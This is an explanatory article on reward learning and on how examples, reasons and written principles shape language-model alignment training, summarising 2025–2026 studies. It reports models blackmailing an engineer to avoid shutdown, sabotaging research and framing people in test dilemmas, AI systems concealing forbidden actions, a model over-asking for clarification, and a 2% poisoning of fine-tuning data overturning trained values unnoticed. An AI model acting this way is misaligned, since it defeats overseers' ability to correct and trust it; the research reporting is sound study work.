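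### When the answers contain mistakes

In Larian and colleagues' analysis, one wrong answer can rule out the true goal permanently. If the person mistakenly prefers the 9-metre route with a wet patch to the dry 12-metre one, a patch can be no worse than three extra metres, which excludes the true value of four. Engineers usually avoid this by treating answers as evidence that may be wrong. A common model gives the probability that a person prefers route A to route B as:

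P(A preferred to B) = exp(βr_A) / [exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)]

Here r is the reward of each route and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. With β = 1, a person would choose the dry 12-metre route (reward −12) over the wet 9-metre one (reward −13) about 73% of the time. If the rewards differed by five instead of one, they would choose the better route over 99% of the time. People are therefore most likely to make mistakes when comparing routes with similar rewards, and these comparisons also narrow down the weights most precisely.

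*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) studied how mistakes affect six kinds of feedback: ratings from one to ten, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. It used ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. A program generated about 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback, using the true reward and policies that had already learned the tasks. For each kind, a neural network learned a reward function, and a new policy learned to maximise it.

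When feedback was accurate, other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. These results are consistent with Larian and colleagues' proof, which concerns unlimited comparisons and doesn't cover ratings or descriptions. Ratings and descriptions also give the size of a reward, while comparisons give only an order.

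Descriptions held up best when Metz and colleagues added random errors. Ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Demonstrations agreed with it less to begin with, but errors affected them less. A few errors sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors made the network pay less attention to pairs that barely differed.

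The success of descriptions is probably weak evidence of what people should provide. The program created each description by grouping similar combinations of situation and action, then giving the average combination in each group the group's average true reward. For a walking robot, a person would have to assign a number to each of 10,000 sets of joint angles, speeds and motor forces. People's errors are also unlikely to follow the simple random pattern the program used.

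A learned reward function can agree closely with the true one and still train a poor policy. For a simulated four-legged robot, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely, but the policies performed well below expert level. For a simulated humanoid, the agreement was weaker, but the policies came close to expert level. An engineer therefore has to test the policy itself, because checking the reward function against human answers may not reveal the problem.

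Combining all six kinds of feedback did not reliably help either. Metz and colleagues averaged the six learned reward functions and trained new policies on the result. For one simulated runner, these policies matched those trained on the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, they did no better than the average for single kinds, and sometimes did worse. In preliminary tests, selected combinations worked better than all six together, so anyone adding another kind of feedback still needs to check that it improves the policy.

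## For language models, do examples or reasons carry over better to new situations?

Language models that answer questions or work as agents will meet situations that nobody anticipated during training. Developers correct them with examples of good answers, judgements about which answer is better, and written principles. Experiments from 2026 suggest that examples carry over better to new situations when the answers also give good reasons. Written principles can add to this effect but are a weak substitute for examples.

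### How examples, judgements and principles enter training

Examples enter through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a written answer. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training minimises:

L = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the two tokens of a short answer, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. The sum covers every token in the answer, so if the answer includes an explanation, the model learns to imitate that too.

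Judgements usually train a reward function, as they do for robots ("Which corrections work for systems that act?"). In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own answers, and training maximises the average of:

r − β log(P_new / P_old)

Here r is the answer's reward, P_new is the model's current probability of giving that answer, and P_old is its probability before this stage. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. For maths problems, a program can check the result and supply r without a human judge.

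A judgement doesn't record the reason behind it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that one preference may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Suppose a person prefers an answer that is both shorter and more honest about its uncertainty. A reward function that favours short answers and one that favours honest answers fit this judgement equally well.

Developers set out written principles for how a model should behave in a document, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. They can show the document to a model that writes or grades training answers, or train a model on texts that discuss it.

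### Does imitation only memorise?

For a time, how a model learned seemed to matter more than what its examples contained. In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, as *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) recounts. They concluded that models trained by imitation tend to memorise their training data, while reinforcement learning carries over better to out-of-distribution problems. *Reasoning Before Translation* also found reinforcement learning consistently better in its own tests on legal texts.

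Other researchers attribute much of the difference to the training data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues' models did not learn from long written reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that imitation could match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable examples.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation, taking into account how much data each method received. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of task, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per problem gave a lower score, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When the model imitated as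 many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, its score was almost as high. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, many of which may contain useful steps, closed the remaining gap.

Imitating the best mixture of solutions even worked better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of that mixture came from a copy of the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so a developer could not have skipped that stage. The larger datasets covered more of the rare methods for solving a problem, which Hou and colleagues think is why they helped. Imitation can therefore generalise well, but how well depends heavily on what the examples cover.

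### Right actions with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied what examples should contain when the aim is good conduct. Anthropic had earlier tested models in fictional dilemmas, and its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened mainly because nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, without tools such as email. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was falling back on what it had learned from stories about AI.

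The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They first trained it on similar dilemmas. Claude wrote the scenarios and the responses, and another language model removed any response in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced the average misconduct rate from 22% to 15%.

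The researchers then changed how Claude wrote its responses. They got the best result by instructing it to think carefully about the role of AI, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model was trained only on the responses. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

The assistant acted properly in both sets but gave different reasons. In one response written without the instructions, it refuses to sabotage a rival system after mainly discussing how each system would affect its assigned goals. In one response written with the instructions, it says that changing performance data would falsify records and plans to object openly through proper channels.

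| Training data | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right actions | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right actions with ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, about 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The amount of data does not explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts each. But the instructions may have improved the assistant's actions as well as its reasons, for example by leading it to object through proper channels instead of merely refusing. Ludan and colleagues shuffled explanations among examples to separate the effect of their content from the effect of their presence ("Can people correct a model by describing its mistakes?"). Kutasov and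 colleagues report no such test, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the reasons themselves.

### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

In the most efficient training data, the user faces the dilemma, rather than the AI, and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect at a power company asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can respond, but an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a threshold, suggests letting easily reversible measures run automatically, and recommends that operations staff and executives work through specific scenarios.

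To write each of these conversations, Claude drafted a scenario from one section of the constitution, improved the user's question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer using that section as a reference. Skipping the improvement to the question raised misconduct to only 2%, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the original model's 22%.

Training on about 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The advice also carried over better to new situations. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on it had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of test-like dilemmas.

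Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiment. Still, it illustrates the danger that training on cases that resemble a test will improve the test result and leave developers with one less way to detect the wider problem.

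### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on principles directly. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a model on them before it learned to hold conversations. Training on a large collection of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail.

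Some of the stories describe a character's thoughts while it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether this psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

Documents worked better than conversations for teaching facts about the constitution. The improvements in conduct also lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently depending on whether they were asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. A model can therefore learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

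More varied training data also helped. In another experiment, the researchers took ordinary conversations with harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The model never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same, but misconduct in the dilemmas fell faster during reinforcement learning.

### Identical examples, different values

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this by adding a stage of document training between pretraining and fine-tuning. They wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese. In one, the model has these tastes because it values affordable things, and in the other because it values American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the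 same conversations, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

The copy trained on the documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the other gave more pro-American answers to political questions. This resembles underspecification in the two-cue bird model, where any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit all the data and the starting weights determine the final ones. The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, and the documents gave the two copies different starting points.

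Li and colleagues then applied the method to two larger models, using dilemmas in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. The spec explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. Each fine-tuning example was a single exchange in which the assistant reasoned in writing before answering the user.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misconduct | Qwen3-32B, misconduct |
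|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

With documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same misconduct rate. But the advantage disappeared for Qwen3-32B when the fine-tuning data included tens of thousands of conversations with written reasoning, because misconduct was then close to zero with or without documents.

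### Reasons or more detailed rules?

A developer who wants to improve a short list of rules can explain them or make them more detailed. To compare these options, Li and colleagues used three specs that shared five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The two longer specs were the same length, and the researchers used the same number of training tokens for all three.

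Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. These results are more direct evidence for the value of reasons than the comparison in *Teaching Claude Why*, but they also suggest that rules with subrules carry over better than rules alone. These rules are ordinary sentences that the model has to interpret, unlike the rules in a logic layer ("What does stating a rule fix, and how can a model obey the rule and still fail?").

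### What happens when examples contradict the documents?

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) independently reproduced part of this work. When Li and colleagues' published models were retested, the misconduct rate after both stages was 3% for Qwen2.5-32B and 11% for Qwen3-32B. The rate for Qwen3-32B was 14% with conversations alone, so the documents had made little difference to it.

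The cheese result was less consistent. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and measured whether documents and conversations had more effect together than their separate effects would predict:

T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is the share of answers that express the value. Suppose, with invented figures, that T is 45% with neither the documents nor the conversations, 55% with the documents alone, 50% with the conversations alone and 70% with both. If the two effects simply added up, T with both would be 60%, so the result is the extra 10 points. Of 12 combinations of model and value, six had a clearly positive result, one was borderline and five showed no clear effect.

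Baines and colleagues then built a test in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. In the fine-tuning examples, both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later led to different choices, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

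The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite approach. Each model was trained on 190 million tokens in the document stage. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in one model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the other. In ordinary conversation, the altered charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

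The bird model may explain why so few examples had so much influence. The starting point affects the result only when more than one solution fits the later data. Conflicting examples add a second equation, such as w₂ − w₁ = 1, and enough training then leads to (0, 1) from any starting weights. Mistakes in the fine-tuning data can therefore easily undo the effect of documents. For the same reason, a person who knows which two motives the data fail to distinguish may be able to correct the model with a few well-chosen examples.

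Li and colleagues' safety training was somewhat more resistant. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the fine-tuning answers for Qwen2.5-32B, misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in the model with documents, compared with 65% in the model without them. When they reversed 20%, misconduct in the model with documents reached 67%, about the same as with no correction.

### Principles that nobody demonstrates

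Written principles are attractive mainly because they could cover behaviour that no example shows. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five fully even without charter documents. For the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions.

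Fine-tuning can even weaken a principle that it doesn't demonstrate. In a second test, the documents described an invented programming language called Python 4. Before fine-tuning, the largest model followed four of the language's rules in 75% of problems designed to require them. After 1,024 fine-tuning examples, most of which used other rules, the rate fell to 50%. The model may have learned from the examples that Python 4 programs don't usually contain the missing features.

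Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and the settings are invented. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used.

### Do other companies find the same?

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggested that training on documents about AIs makes a model behave more like those AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on about 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, another on the same number about AIs that chose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned to reason through imitation and reinforcement learning.

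On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the good documents helped and the bad ones hurt. In more varied conversations, the two kinds gave similar results, and both did at least as well as no documents. On tests of agents, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made the topic more prominent to the model. This result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who had found that documents alone did much less than documents followed by examples of good conduct, because this experiment included no such examples after the documents.

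Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* combined both stages, documents and conversations, on Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote and rewrote single exchanges in which the assistant gives difficult advice. Training on these exchanges improved results on all four safety tests, which included email agents threatened with replacement and a simulated therapy client with delusions. Documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the conversations, but the team worked for many weeks before getting a positive result from them. Early versions of the trained model could name the desired traits more often but did not reliably act on them.

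The team also tried training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of imitating only the better one. This sometimes worked slightly better, but the training was harder to keep stable.

Examples also caused problems. To teach Gemini when to check what a user wants, Google DeepMind wrote conversations in which Gemini asks for clarification of vague requests. The model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the set contained too few cases where the model should just answer. Google DeepMind now uses a language model to search each dataset for patterns like this before training.

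Reinforcement learning can also carry good conduct into new areas without training on documents. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) added a small share of scenarios that reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction to OpenAI's usual training. The resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health scenarios alone reduced deception and cheating in other areas. The rewarded traits include explaining one's thinking, so the study does not test the effect of training on actions without reasons.

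### How far is too far?

Research on harmful training offers one way to predict how widely a correction will generalise. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in other situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the model's internal features before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. In all 12 settings, misbehaviour was less common on more distant prompts.

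If good conduct spreads in the same way, advice about dilemmas may work because the model represents a user's dilemma and its own similarly, even though one involves a conversation and the other involves sending emails. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure how similar these representations are. If they are right about the advice, developers should choose examples by how similarly the model represents them and the new situations. A person can't judge that similarity from the text alone.

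Anthropic does not treat the problem as solved. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company increasingly needs to inspect what happens inside its models, to understand misconduct and to anticipate how training will shape their behaviour. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. That study's main experiments used fictional dilemmas and the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, so the near-zero misconduct in them is weak evidence of how newer models behave with access to real systems.

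People also supplied little of the training data in these studies. At Anthropic, people wrote the constitution and the instructions, while Claude wrote the scenarios, answers and documents. This makes the correction easy to extend, but the result then depends on the model used in place of people. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing responses with the reward model that Anthropic used at the time, but this worked even less well than the filter that had reduced misconduct only to 15%. They think the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such dilemmas. For the advice data, they used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to correct.
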